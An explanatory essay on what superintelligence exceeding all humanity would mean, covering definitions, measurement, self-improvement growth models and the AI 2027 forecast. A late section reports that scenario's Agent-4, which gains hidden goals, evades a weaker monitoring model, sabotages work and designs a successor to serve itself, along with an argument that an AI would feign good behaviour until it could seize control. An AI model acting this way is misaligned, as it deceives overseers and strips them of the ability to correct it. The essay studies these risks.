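# Superintelligence far beyond all of humanity combined, and how its arrival would differ from AI replacing workers

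## What it means for AI to be smarter than all humans combined

Superintelligence usually means artificial intelligence that far exceeds human ability across almost every kind of intellectual work. It remains hypothetical, although today's systems already beat people at many separate tasks. Researchers have argued about the idea since the 1960s, and some forecasters now expect machines that outperform all of humanity combined. Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, said in The Economist's July 2026 interview *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity* that AI "may exceed the sum of human intelligence in about and around five years" (quoted in Ingham, 2026, *Musk says AI will surpass human intelligence within five years*).

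Musk's forecasts are often premature, as Fortune (2024) observed, but before judging the date we need to know what would have to be true of the world in 2031 for the claim to be correct. "Sum" suggests addition, and it is hard to say what should be added. IQ scores can't be added because they place a person relative to other people, with 100 as the average, so two people of average IQ do not make a 200. Eight billion people who think separately are also not equivalent to eight billion people with universities, firms and libraries. The claim needs a yardstick, and writers on machine intelligence have proposed several over sixty years. These yardsticks differ a good deal in whom the machine has to outperform.

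### Whom the machine has to beat

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system about as capable as a typical person on most cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is a system that outperforms large, well-organised groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. Both definitions follow *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026). *A Definition of AGI* (2025) instead requires the versatility of a well-educated adult, scored from 0 to 100% on the test batteries that psychologists use on people. In *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?*, El Louadi and Ben Romdhane (2025) blame much of the confusion in the debate on the many writers who treat AGI, superintelligence and ultraintelligence as the same thing. Musk predicts superintelligence beyond humanity, the far end of ASI, in which a system (or a population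 of systems) outperforms all living humans together.

The oldest standard for superintelligence is lower than surpassing all humans combined. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Such a machine has to beat the best physicist at physics and the best chess player at chess, but it does not have to beat ten thousand physicists who share their results. Good used the definition mainly to argue that such a machine could design a better one, since designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, and that the result would be an "intelligence explosion".

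Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, split Good's idea into grades. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", which Chalmers also calls superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. This is a much higher bar than Good's, but the comparison is still with one person. The mouse analogy also makes it hard to measure superintelligence by adding up human intelligence. No number of mice would prove a theorem, however well they cooperated. If AI++ is as far beyond people as people are beyond mice, perhaps no number of people could equal it.

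*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) grades AI systems by percentile. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, a "Competent" system reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "Expert" the 90th, and a "Virtuoso" the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system outperforms 100% of humans. This top level compares the system with each person individually, not with all of humanity combined.

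Genewein and colleagues compare ASI with a large organisation rather than an individual. Under their definition, an ASI must reliably outperform a hypothetical group of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts, about the size of an entire specialised research field or a large corporation. The experts work on a single problem for ten years with the technology, education and textbooks of 2010, and the ASI must finish faster, "say by a factor of 10 or more". It must do this on virtually all tasks, which excludes AlphaGo and AlphaFold because each is superhuman in only one domain, Go and protein folding respectively.

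Limiting humans to the tools of 2010 keeps the bar of "the best that humans can do" from rising with technology. People with better tools can do more, and at the limit they could match any ASI by first building one and then handing it the problem. Genewein and colleagues also considered a bar they call "human obsolescence", under which a system is an ASI once a large group of humans can add practically nothing to its performance. They judged this bar higher, perhaps much higher, because people who work with AI may go on contributing far into the superhuman range. They set it aside partly because it could wrongly suggest that people would no longer be needed at all. Even if people had no thinking left to add, they would still have to direct the system towards results that people find worthwhile.

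A group of 50,000 experts working for a decade does 500,000 expert-years of work, which the ASI compresses into a year at most. That is an enormous amount of thought about one problem, but it equals the yearly labour of only about one in 16,000 people now alive. A system could therefore meet DeepMind's threshold on any problem it was given and still fall far short of humanity's total output, if there were only enough computers to run it on a few problems at once. Whether an ASI is also a superintelligence beyond humanity depends on how many copies can run, which the definition doesn't specify.

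A standard like this is also hard to turn into a test. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) puts superintelligence at the top of a ladder of measurable levels. For each family of tasks, testers take the gap between the system's average quality and that of a team of experts under the same constraints, and divide it by the gap's standard error. The system needs a ratio of, for example, 2 or more in every family, along with signs that its self-improvement keeps speeding up. But the ratio measures how sure testers can be that the system is ahead, not how far ahead it is. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so with enough tasks, a system only slightly better than the experts can reach the same threshold as one that is vastly better. If the gap has a standard deviation of 10 points across tasks, a family of 10,000 tasks has a standard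 error of 0.1 points, and a lead of 0.2 points is enough for a ratio of 2.

### A score over every possible task

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who also co-wrote the DeepMind report, proposed a far more general measure in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They picture an agent, which may be a person or a program, interacting with an environment in turns. On each turn the agent receives an observation and a reward, then picks an action. In one of their toy examples, someone tosses two coins and the agent is rewarded for correctly guessing how many will land heads. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to guess one every time, which is right half the time. Almost any game, problem or test fits this format.

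The Legg-Hutter score is a weighted average of the total reward an agent can expect in each environment that a computer program could generate. No environment pays out more than 1 in total. Simpler environments get more weight, and each extra bit in the shortest program that generates an environment halves its weight.

The weights are uneven partly because there are infinitely many environments, so an even average over them does not exist. Legg and Hutter also wanted to reward agents for preferring simple explanations. They give a fourth-degree polynomial that produces 2, 4, 6, 8 and then 58, but anyone who sees those first four numbers expects 10. An agent that predicts 10 will sometimes be wrong, but the environments in which 10 comes next carry more weight.

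Nobody can compute this score, even with faster computers, because its weights depend on the shortest program for each environment, and no procedure can always find that program. Proving that a program is the shortest would require knowing what every shorter program eventually produces, but no method can always tell whether a program will ever stop. Genewein and colleagues therefore use the score to describe a continuum of intelligence rather than to test systems. On this continuum, the exact thresholds for AGI and ASI matter less than the distance between them. The continuum ends at AIXI, a mathematically defined agent that has the highest possible score and that computers can only approximate.

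The Legg-Hutter score has a maximum, which makes it awkward to compare an AI with the sum of all humans. Rewards are capped at 1 and the weights add up to no more than 1, so no agent can score above 1. If the average person scores more than one eight-billionth, the scores of everyone alive add up to more than 1, and then nothing, not even AIXI, could exceed the sum of human intelligence. The mistake is surely in adding the scores, because they rate individual agents and their total means as little as a total of IQs.

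### What the orders of magnitude count

An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so a system six orders of magnitude beyond humanity would be a million times greater by some measure. The three forms of superintelligence that the philosopher Nick Bostrom described in a 2014 book suggest three possible measures. *Superintelligence 5*, a post written for a reading group on the book, sets them out. A speed superintelligence does what a human does, but faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects, and it improves when someone adds members or organises them better. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that humans in practice cannot.

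The number of AIs is the easiest of these to measure. The unit is the human-equivalent, the amount of AI work that equals the output of one person at normal speed. Software can be copied perfectly, including its accumulated experience, so the number can grow with the supply of computers. Genewein and colleagues extrapolate that, for every AI instance running today, ten more years of recent trends would allow more copies than there are people. But it would be odd to assume that a million times as many workers would produce a million times as much science. *Superintelligence 5* notes that ten people searching the internet for one fact find it only a bit sooner than one person does. A commenter under the post claimed that significant advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000, while the number of scientists probably rose by about as much. Another replied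 that earlier scientists had taken the easy discoveries. The first commenter's figures come from an informal tally and are weak evidence.

Speed can also be measured, by comparing how long two minds take to do the same work. Bostrom imagined an emulation, a brain copied into software, that runs ten thousand times faster than the original and writes a PhD thesis in an afternoon. That is about right, since five hours at that rate equal 50,000 hours, or nearly six years without sleep. The comparison must time the thinking rather than the components. Good expected computers to send pulses perhaps a million times faster than the brain, but still thought that an ultraintelligent machine would probably need to be "ultraparallel", with very many operations going on at once.

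AI systems could match humanity's total thinking through a combination of number and speed. If 800,000 systems each thought about as well as a typical person but ten thousand times faster, they would get through as many hours of thinking as eight billion people in the same time. On this reading, Musk's forecast could come true without any system having a thought that an ordinary person could not have had, given enough time. Chalmers would not count the speed-up as added intelligence, because he stipulates that an increase in speed, with no other relevant change, leaves intelligence the same.

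Quality of thought has no unit. People can roughly rank it, placing a great mathematician above a median student and the student above a mouse, but a ranking doesn't show how many times better one is than another. *Superintelligence 5* says it is "not obvious how to multiply qualitative intelligence by a particular factor". Chalmers found the same problem in Good's argument for an intelligence explosion. For almost any measure of intelligence on which the argument succeeds, there is a rescaled one, perhaps logarithmic, on which it fails. On a base-10 logarithmic scale, for example, a millionfold gap becomes a gap of six points. Hours and workers can be counted and compared as multiples, but a multiple for quality depends on an intuition about which scale feels natural.

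One could measure a system by how many experts, working for how many years, would match what it does. DeepMind's bar works this way, and the approach is sensible for many tasks. It fails for tasks that no number of people could do, and Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* identifies superintelligence by such tasks, describing feats beyond any human "or even collection of humans". Chalmers drops the single measure and compares particular capacities, such as programming or a specific kind of reasoning. Some of these have natural counts, like bugs fixed or theorems proved, so a forecast of "a thousand times more" can be tested. When no capacity is named, "many orders of magnitude smarter" is best read as a claim about number and speed, plus a hope or fear about quality.

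### Definitions by the jobs AI can do

Companies and governments have often defined advanced AI by the work it can do. OpenAI's 2018 charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A 1997 definition, from a discussion of international security, covered systems usable in almost any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. *Keep the Future Human* gives a more personal definition, under which AGI could do any job done mainly by computer or phone at least as well as the person who does it.

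Such definitions are practical, because payrolls and prices give some sign of whether people still do the work. But they can't measure ability beyond what people can do, because a list of jobs contains only human work. A system that does every job on the list scores the same as one that also settles questions that would defeat a whole research field. In practice, these definitions also mix ability with cost and custom. A firm may replace a clerk with a program that is worse at the job but much cheaper, and a court may keep a human judge whom a machine could outperform, because the law requires a person. Morris and colleagues deliberately avoid this mixture, since one principle behind their ladder is to grade a system's potential and not its deployment.

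Worker replacement, in which AI takes over tasks and jobs that people are paid to do, can therefore happen before or after superintelligence arrives. Musk predicts different dates for the two. According to The Economist, he thinks AI may surpass the sum of human intelligence within five years, while robots in the workplace will help to bring "amazing abundance" within ten, with human work becoming "optional" at some point along the way.

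How much the two will differ depends a good deal on whether a large quantity of machine thinking turns into better thinking. Bostrom held that any of the three forms of superintelligence could eventually develop the technology to create the others. Wilks (2019) found this conclusion odd, at least for intelligence that is merely sped up. Forecasters fall into roughly three camps on this question. Some expect a feedback loop in which AI improves AI and quickly goes from human level to far beyond it. Others expect human-level systems to be copied and sped up until very many of them collectively outperform humanity. Sceptics do not expect AI to reach such a stage, or think that reaching it would change little by itself.

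## The view that AI improving AI leads quickly from human level to far beyond it

On this view, AI would not stay at about human level for long, because it could do the research that makes AI better. In this process, which researchers call recursive self-improvement, AI systems produce better AI systems, which then do more of the research. Good's argument started from an ultraintelligent machine, but in current versions, a system that is very good at AI research could start the process even if it is poor at law or comedy. Its successors could learn those skills later.

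This view depends on human ability not being a ceiling for AI, and on AI passing that level quickly. *The Problem* (2024), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues against a ceiling on the grounds that evolution had only begun to explore possible minds when it produced ours, and that it worked under odd constraints. For example, the human birth canal can only widen so far before it interferes with walking upright, and this limited the growth of the brain. Engineers, by contrast, can sometimes give an AI ten times as much computing power just by connecting ten times as many chips.

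MIRI cites the board game Go as evidence that AI can pass human level quickly. Within about a year, Go programs went from never having won a match against the weakest human professionals to never losing one against the best. A later program, AlphaGo Zero, learned without any human games and overtook every human player in three days. This is good evidence that human ability is not a natural limit, but much weaker evidence about how quickly AI would pass it in research, where feedback is slower. A Go program can play itself millions of times, and the result of each game is immediately clear, while someone who changes a training method may wait weeks to learn whether the change helped.

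### How the loop works

A company can improve its AI with more computing power (compute) or with better software, meaning the algorithms and data that turn compute into ability. The fast version of the argument relies on software because, as *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) explains, a company can use a better algorithm almost immediately, whereas a better chip design takes a long time to reach the factories and be produced in quantity. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland belong to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that has done more than anyone else to quantify this view.

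Suppose a company has a fixed stock of chips and an AI that can do all of its researchers' work. Once the AI finds a way to run equally capable copies of itself on half the compute, the same chips can run twice as many copies, or the company can use the freed compute to train a more capable system. Either way, a larger or better workforce does the next round of research. This feedback loop is much weaker while people do the research, because a more efficient algorithm does not create more people to improve it.

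Lifland divides this research into coding, which covers everything involved in implementing an experiment, and "research taste," which covers choosing which experiments to run and interpreting the results. In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, he recalled that even infinitely productive coders would speed up software progress only about fifteenfold in the group's current model, because they would still have to wait for chips to run their experiments. Better taste gets more out of each experiment, so it has the same effect as having more chips. The group therefore expects a very fast intelligence explosion, if there is one, to come mostly from taste.

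A loop of this kind does not have to speed up. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, compare it with the growth of the human population. More people could farm more land and invent better ways to farm it, which fed still more people. Each doubling of the population came faster than the last. Growing from 200 million to 400 million took about 1,100 years, but growing from 3.2 billion to 6.4 billion took only about 40. That pattern has since ended because people began to have fewer children, well before the world ran out of food.

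### When each doubling comes sooner than the last

Economists who study growth have a common way of writing such a loop down. Let S be the efficiency of AI software, measured by how much research a given set of chips can do. Its growth rate rises with research effort and falls as researchers use up the easy improvements:

growth rate of S = c × (research effort)^λ ÷ S^β

The constant c sets the initial pace. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much more research effort speeds up progress. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is lower, progress less than doubles because researchers partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, each doubling of S halves the growth rate that the same effort produces.

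While people do the research, effort depends on hiring. Once AI does all of it on a fixed stock of chips, effort grows in proportion to S, so S can take its place in the formula:

growth rate of S = c × S^(λ−β)

If λ is greater than β, growth speeds up as software improves. If they are equal, S doubles at regular intervals, and if λ is smaller, each doubling takes longer than the last. The ratio λ/β is r, the returns to research, which is how many times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of total research effort, so progress accelerates when r is above 1. Lifland's condition for an explosion has the same form. M must be greater than β, where M is the number of orders of magnitude of research effort that AI gains, through better taste, from one order of magnitude of software efficiency.

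The table below is an illustration, not a forecast. It sets β at 1 and assumes that the first doubling takes three months.

| r | Each doubling compared with the last | 10 doublings (about a thousandfold) | 33 doublings (about ten orders of magnitude) | Length of the 33rd doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 13% shorter | 17 months | 23 months | about a day |
| 1 | the same | 30 months | about 8 years | 3 months |
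| 0.8 | 15% longer | 5 years | about 160 years | 21 years |

These values of r are close together, and published estimates fall on both sides of 1. The slowest case takes between three and four times as long as the fastest to achieve the first thousandfold gain, but more than eighty times as long to achieve a gain of ten orders of magnitude. Someone who thinks r is a little below 1 could therefore expect AI software to become a thousand times more efficient within several years, and still think that no one now alive will see the full ten orders of magnitude. The dispute over r matters much more for superintelligence beyond all of humanity than for AI that is only a good deal better than people.

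The speed also depends on β. If r stays at 1.2 but β is 0.5, the 33 doublings take about 40 months instead of 23.

Besides software, Davidson and colleagues consider loops in which AI designs better chips and AI with robots builds more of them. Leaving aside regulation and other human obstacles, they put the chance that each loop could sustain acceleration by itself at roughly 50% for software, 65% for chip design and 80% for chip production. The r values of loops that run together add up, so software with an r of 0.8 could still be part of an accelerating process. But factories take time to build, so an explosion that had to wait for them would take much longer to get going than one that needed only software.

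### What the formula leaves out

At r = 1.2, the formula makes S infinite about a week after the 33rd doubling. This can't happen, so the formula must fail before then. Any given piece of thinking presumably requires some minimum amount of compute, and r must fall below 1 as software approaches that minimum. Davidson and colleagues therefore treat acceleration as one part of an S-shaped curve. In an extreme case that Lifland gives, an AI that would speed up today's research a millionfold would make very little progress if software were already close to its limit.

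The distance to the limit matters as much as r. GATE, a model of AI and the economy from the research group Epoch AI, caps software efficiency at 10,000 times today's level by default. An earlier model by Tom Davidson allows a factor of a trillion. Kokotajlo and Lifland consider 10,000 far too low, but if that cap is right, the loop ends after about 13 doublings whatever the value of r, and software alone can't improve efficiency by ten orders of magnitude.

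Retraining also takes time. Many improvements don't help until a company trains a new model with them, and if that takes a month, efficiency can't keep doubling every day. Eth and Davidson (2025) reply in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that better algorithms have also made training runs and experiments more efficient, so retraining could keep getting faster too. This is a reasonable answer, but it doesn't remove the delay. When the AI Futures Project added retraining to its simulations in 2026, very fast takeoffs became less likely.

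Finally, greater efficiency does not necessarily mean greater intelligence. A ten-billionfold gain in efficiency would let the same chips run ten billion times as many copies of an AI researcher, but the copies might be no cleverer than the original. Davidson and colleagues count an improvement in ability as one doubling of efficiency if it helps AI research as much as a doubling would. That makes sense for tracking the feedback loop, which is driven by research. But S then measures how useful AI is for improving AI, and it is hard to say what a given rise in S would mean for medicine or military strategy.

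Kokotajlo and Lifland think that the usual measurements miss most of the gain. Researchers can fairly easily measure how much less compute a 2025 algorithm needs to match the AI of 2015, but it is much harder to measure how much more compute a 2015 algorithm would need to match the AI of 2025, and possibly no amount would be enough. In their example, the chess champion Magnus Carlsen could study for billions of years and still lose to the best chess engines. They conclude that the true r is higher than estimates based on efficiency measurements.

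### From a superhuman coder to superintelligence in nine months

The best-known account of how this might happen is AI 2027, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Scott Alexander and Romeo Dean published in April 2025. It is about a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. In March 2027, OpenBrain has a "superhuman coder", which matches the company's best engineer at any coding task in AI research, works 30 times faster, and is cheap enough to run in large numbers. By December, OpenBrain has ASI.

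Kokotajlo and Lifland place two milestones between the superhuman coder and ASI. The first, a superhuman AI researcher, does for all AI research what the coder does for coding. The second, a superintelligent AI researcher, is better than the best human researcher by twice the gap between the company's best researcher and its median one. Their ASI is about that far ahead of the best professional in every kind of cognitive work. This is a lower bar than DeepMind's because it compares the system with individuals.

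For each step, they guess how long people would need without help from AI, and how many times faster software progress goes with that help. Their median estimates follow.

| Step | Time with human researchers only | Speed-up at the start and end of the step | Time with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 years | 5 to 25 times | about 4 months |
| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years | 25 to 250 times | about 4 months |
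| Superintelligent AI researcher to ASI | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 times | about 2 months |

In the forecast, more than a century of human research fits into less than a year because research speeds up faster than the amount of work grows. The timing is very uncertain. If the AI coder arrives in March 2027, the forecast's 80% range for ASI runs from June 2027 to after 2100.

The speed-up of 25 in this forecast depends heavily on judgement. One method multiplied together all the ways in which superhuman researchers might help and gave 417, which Kokotajlo and Lifland set aside because it felt too high. Another started with human researchers working 30 times faster. Each would have a thirtieth of the compute per hour of thought, so the forecasters cut the gain from 30 to 7. They multiplied this by 3 for having 30 times as many researchers and by 2.5 for making them all as good as the best, then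 roughly halved the result because copies of one mind share its blind spots. This gave 26. A third method, which adjusted the answers of five people who had worked at leading AI companies, gave 24. By these estimates, 900 times as much labour, all of the best human quality, speeds up progress only about 25 times, so extra labour brings sharply diminishing returns even in the forecast that people cite most for a fast takeoff.

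After that, most of the further speed-up comes from the quality of the AI researchers. Kokotajlo and Lifland asked eight friends who had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone at the company were as good as its best researcher, compared with everyone being at the median. The typical answer was about six times, with a factor of 3.25 due to research taste. A superintelligent researcher is two such gaps above the best human, so they squared 3.25, got about ten, and raised the speed-up from 25 to 250. This assumes that better taste keeps speeding up research at the same rate above the human range, where nobody has any data. They argue that it would be a coincidence if the best person alive today were at the limit. They suggest that a million Earths would probably contain someone with about ten times better taste, and that human minds are only a small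 part of the range of possible minds. They call this reasoning highly speculative, which seems right.

The estimates of human-only time also depend heavily on how long the first leap takes. Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose that it takes ten years of research to build an AI as good as the company's median researcher, and five more to make the leap to the superhuman one. They then assume that a leap twice as large needs twice as many doublings of total research, which gives 19 years for the next step. This implies an r of about 4. If the first leap takes ten years instead of five, the same formula gives 60 years for the next step, and at the same speed-ups that step lasts about eleven months instead of four. Someone who finds ten years as plausible as five could accept the method and still expect a much slower takeoff.

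A common objection to such speed-ups is Amdahl's law, which holds that the parts of a process that aren't sped up limit how fast the whole can go. If running experiments takes half of researchers' time and AI can't shorten that half, progress should at most double. Kokotajlo and Lifland answer that this treats the list of experiments as fixed. An AI with better research taste would run different experiments, and if each were ten times as informative, progress would be ten times as fast even if each took as long as before. I think this answer is sound, but it makes the forecast depend even more on how much research taste can improve.

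The group has since become more cautious about this. In AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), better taste alone makes successive doublings faster in only 38% of simulations, and in the median case each doubling takes 20% longer than the last. The forecasters have also moved their dates later, although in 2026 they judged that the world was moving at 70 to 90% of the scenario's pace. The original 2025 forecast conservatively assumed that OpenBrain would get no additional compute during the takeoff.

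In the AI 2027 scenario, a company called OpenBrain is running 300,000 copies of a system called Agent-4 by September 2027. Each copy is better at AI research than any person and thinks about 50 times as fast. Together they do as many hours of thinking as 15 million people, or about one in 500 of those now alive. That is far less than humanity's total, so the scenario's claim that AI reaches the threshold of superintelligence depends on the quality of the AI's thinking rather than on the number of copies and their speed.

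The scenario's speed-up later reaches a million, by 2035. Kokotajlo and Lifland explain that this figure is a sort of average of two cases rather than strictly a speed. In some fields ASI might work a thousand times faster than people, and in others it might make discoveries that human civilisation could never have made, which makes the multiple effectively infinite. They admit that they are unsure how to handle this. A thousand and infinity have no finite average, so the figure is best read as meaning that some discoveries would be beyond people altogether.

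### Why its holders treat this as a separate stage

If this view is correct, human labour stops mattering to AI progress at a fairly definite point. The AI Futures Project defines its superhuman AI researcher as one that makes all human researchers obsolete. Until such an AI exists, progress depends partly on how many good researchers a company can hire and how fast they can think and check results, but afterwards it depends on chips and the AI itself. In AI 2027, OpenBrain's staff can barely follow the work by September 2027, and they relate to the AI much as a board of directors relates to a company.

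The rest of the economy need not have changed much by then. OpenBrain releases its best system, Agent-5, to the public only in 2028, when it is already superintelligent. Agent-5 then begins to transform the economy, and people lose their jobs to it. A loop that runs inside one company needs AI to replace a few thousand researchers and can start before AI replaces accountants and drivers. This is largely why people who hold this view think employment figures would be a poor warning of superintelligence.

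Their other reason concerns mistakes in alignment, the work of giving AI systems the goals that their makers intend. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that engineers can study and repair failures only until an AI becomes able to defeat any attempt to stop or alter it. After that, an AI with the wrong goals would resist repair and win. Alignment methods therefore have to work the first time they are used on an AI that powerful, although engineers can test them only on weaker systems. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to launching a space probe, which engineers can test as much as they like on the ground but can't reach once it is in space.

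In this argument, the consequences of a mistake jump, but ability could rise smoothly, just as water can rise steadily behind a dam until it goes over the top. The argument could therefore hold even if r is below 1 and AI takes decades to get far beyond people. A fast loop would make things worse, because it would leave less time to learn from systems that people could still correct. MIRI thinks superintelligence would very likely pursue goals of its own, and that these would very likely be the wrong ones. It concludes that the expected outcome with anything like present methods is human extinction.

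The argument depends on whether lessons from weaker systems carry over to stronger ones. Engineers often extrapolate successfully, and slow progress would give them a long series of systems, each only slightly more capable than the last. But this helps only if the AI behaves the same way when it can take control as when it can't. An AI that wanted control would have good reason to behave well until it could succeed, so a record of good behaviour would be weaker evidence than it looks.

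AI 2027 describes one way people could lose the ability to correct such an error. OpenBrain's training rewards Agent-4 for answers that look honest, and outside a narrow range of checkable tasks the training can't distinguish these from honest ones. Agent-4 ends up with goals of its own. OpenBrain monitors it with an older system, Agent-3, which isn't capable enough to understand what Agent-4 is doing. The company's researchers find signs of sabotage, though no proof, and its rival DeepCent is only two months behind. A committee of company leaders and government officials votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. Agent-4 then designs Agent-5 to protect Agent-4's interests instead of following OpenBrain's rules. In the scenario, December 2027 is probably the last month in which people had any plausible chance of controlling their future.

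The error becomes permanent here because the AI does the alignment research for its own successor. If people did that work, a flaw in one system could still get into the next, but nobody would be trying to put it there.

The scenario has a second ending in which the committee slows down. OpenBrain brings in outside researchers and switches to a design whose written reasoning people can read, so they can catch misaligned goals as they emerge. It then builds a superintelligence that obeys the committee. In this ending, a serious error can still be corrected in the autumn of 2027, about six months after the superhuman coder arrives, but a few months of extra work happen to be enough. Lifland said the team also tried to write a good ending in which alignment took much longer, but had trouble finding one that seemed realistic because it was so hard to imagine rival countries agreeing to wait.

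## The view that superintelligence builds up from very many human-level systems

AI might outperform humanity without any single system being cleverer than a capable person. A company of engineers can design and build an airliner, which none of them could do alone. People who hold this view expect that enough copies of a human-level system, running fast and working together well, would similarly amount to superintelligence.

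Genewein and colleagues treat running very many human-level systems as one of several routes from AGI to ASI, alongside larger models, new kinds of algorithm and the feedback loop in which AI improves AI. They consider a case where individual systems stop improving at about human level while computing power keeps growing. Companies could then run millions or billions of these systems, each perhaps orders of magnitude faster than a person, and Genewein and colleagues find it hard to see how this would not count as ASI. The argument requires AGI, a great many chips and a way to organise the work, but not returns to research above 1 or an AI with better research taste than the best scientist.

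On this view, worker replacement and superintelligence are one process. The same systems that draft contracts and fix software outperform humanity once there are enough of them, with no abrupt change when their combined ability passes ours. Employment figures should therefore give some warning of superintelligence, whereas people who expect AI to improve itself rapidly inside one company think these figures would show little.

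### How fast the numbers could grow

Effective compute is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that run on it. Genewein and colleagues estimate its growth from three trends of the past decade. Each year, a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing power, investment in chips grows about 2.5 times, and algorithms improve enough to do the same work with a third of the compute. They multiply these to get 1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25, which they round down to 10 times a year.

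In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) estimate how many AIs of a given ability the world could run, which they call the "AI population". Each year, the compute available for running AI grows about 2.5-fold and the cost of running a system of fixed ability falls about tenfold, so the population can grow 25-fold. Prices give some support for the tenfold figure. In late 2022, OpenAI charged $20 for GPT-3.5 to process a million tokens, the fragments of words that language models read and write. Less than three years later, a better model cost about $0.04. Improvements that companies make after the main training, such as teaching a model to use tools, might raise the population's growth to 75-fold a year.

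These rates can be used to estimate how long growth by "many orders of magnitude" would take. The table starts from the point where AI systems do as much thinking as all of humanity, and gives the time they would then need to reach a million times as much.

| Growth each year | Basis | Years to grow a millionfold |
|---|---|---|
| 25× | MacAskill and Moorhouse's AI population | 4.3 |
| 10× | Genewein and colleagues' effective compute | 6 |
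| 4× | Genewein and colleagues' estimate without any growth in investment | 10 |

The slowest rate is the easiest to defend, because the others need spending or chip production to keep growing very fast. Investment that grows 2.5 times a year is 244 times as large after six years and about 9,500 times as large after ten. Even from a base of $100 billion a year, it would reach about $950 trillion a year after ten years, several times what the whole world economy now produces. So the ten-year version of the 10× trend can't happen unless AI first makes the economy far larger.

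MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect some slowing, because they think limits on power and other inputs will hold the growth of effective training compute to about 5 times a year over the next decade, instead of 10 or more. If running costs improve at this slower rate too, and the compute for running AI still grows 2.5 times a year, the AI population grows 12.5 times a year and the millionfold increase takes five and a half years instead of 4.3. Halving the growth rate adds only a little over a year, and whether growth continues for that long matters much more.

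The rates describe how cheaply a company can run a system of fixed ability, but Genewein and colleagues point out that much useful work may require the newest and largest models. This is especially likely where systems compete, as in cybersecurity, because a cheap defender is of little use against an expensive attacker. Companies may also spend much of their new compute on research and simulations. In either case, the number of AI workers would grow more slowly than effective compute.

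If the amount of work AI does grows anywhere near 25 times a year, people and AI would do comparable amounts only briefly. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare AI with human researchers, whose total effort grows by less than 5% a year. If the two are equal now, a year earlier AI did only 4% as much research as people, and a year later it will do about 25 times as much. If AI's effort grows 4 times a year instead, the same change takes between four and five years. A gradual build-up could therefore look sudden to anyone who waits to prepare until AI does a noticeable share of the work.

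Matching the world's researchers also falls far short of matching everyone. If one person in a thousand does research, AI would have to grow another thousandfold to match all of humanity. That would take a little over two years at 25-fold growth a year, or five years at fourfold growth.

### Chips and brains

The dates in the table start from parity with humanity. Comparing the world's AI chips with the world's brains gives a crude estimate of how far away that is. Nobody knows how much computing power it takes to match a brain. In a 2020 study for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith thought that 10^15 operations a second would more likely than not be enough, given the right software, and gave a range of roughly 10^13 to 10^17.

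If each human brain performs 10^15 operations a second, eight billion brains perform 8 × 10^24. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 10^15, so matching humanity would take about eight billion H100s. The world has far fewer. If its AI chips were equivalent to 40 million H100s, a round figure for illustration, humanity would have 200 times their computing power. If the chips' total computing power grew by a factor of 3.75 a year, the product of Genewein and colleagues' figures for chips and investment, they would match humanity in about four years.

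Carlsmith's range matters more than the exact number of chips. 40 million H100s already match four billion brains, half of humanity, if a brain needs only 10^13 operations a second, but just 400,000 brains if it needs 10^17. Growth in computing power would take about seven years to make up that difference.

This comparison also leaves out software, which determines how much work the chips can do. An inefficient program might need a thousand H100s to do what one person does, and a very efficient one might do the work of many people on a single chip. The figures for chips and brains suggest that hardware won't keep AI below humanity's total thinking for long once somebody knows how to build a human-level system that runs on about as much compute as a brain, but they can't be used to predict when that will be.

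### What copies have that employees lack

A firm that wants a thousand more human engineers has to find them, and someone has to spend years training them, but a firm with one good AI engineer can copy it, memory included. Genewein and colleagues write that a company could give one system many lifetimes of simulated practice in a specialism, start thousands of copies when demand rises, and stop them when demand falls without losing anything they know.

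Copies can also share what they learn. People pass on knowledge through speech and textbooks, and much of it gets lost. An AI system can store everything it saw and did, and other systems can replay the record. If the copies all run on the same neural network, they can pool the small changes that learning makes to the network, so each copy benefits directly from the others' experience.

AI systems can also communicate far faster than people. Today's language models can take in several books in seconds. A human manager can listen to only a few people, so large organisations have layers of managers who each summarise what they hear from the layer below. An AI chief executive could almost literally talk to every employee, and might need few layers or none. Genewein and colleagues also consider the opposite arrangement, in which AI agents buy and sell tasks through auctions and nobody directs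 the whole system.

Human groups do well because they divide the work and because their members know and notice different things. A million copies of one system can divide the work very finely, but they may all notice the same things. Companies can give the copies different instructions and reading material, but how much real variety this creates is an open question.

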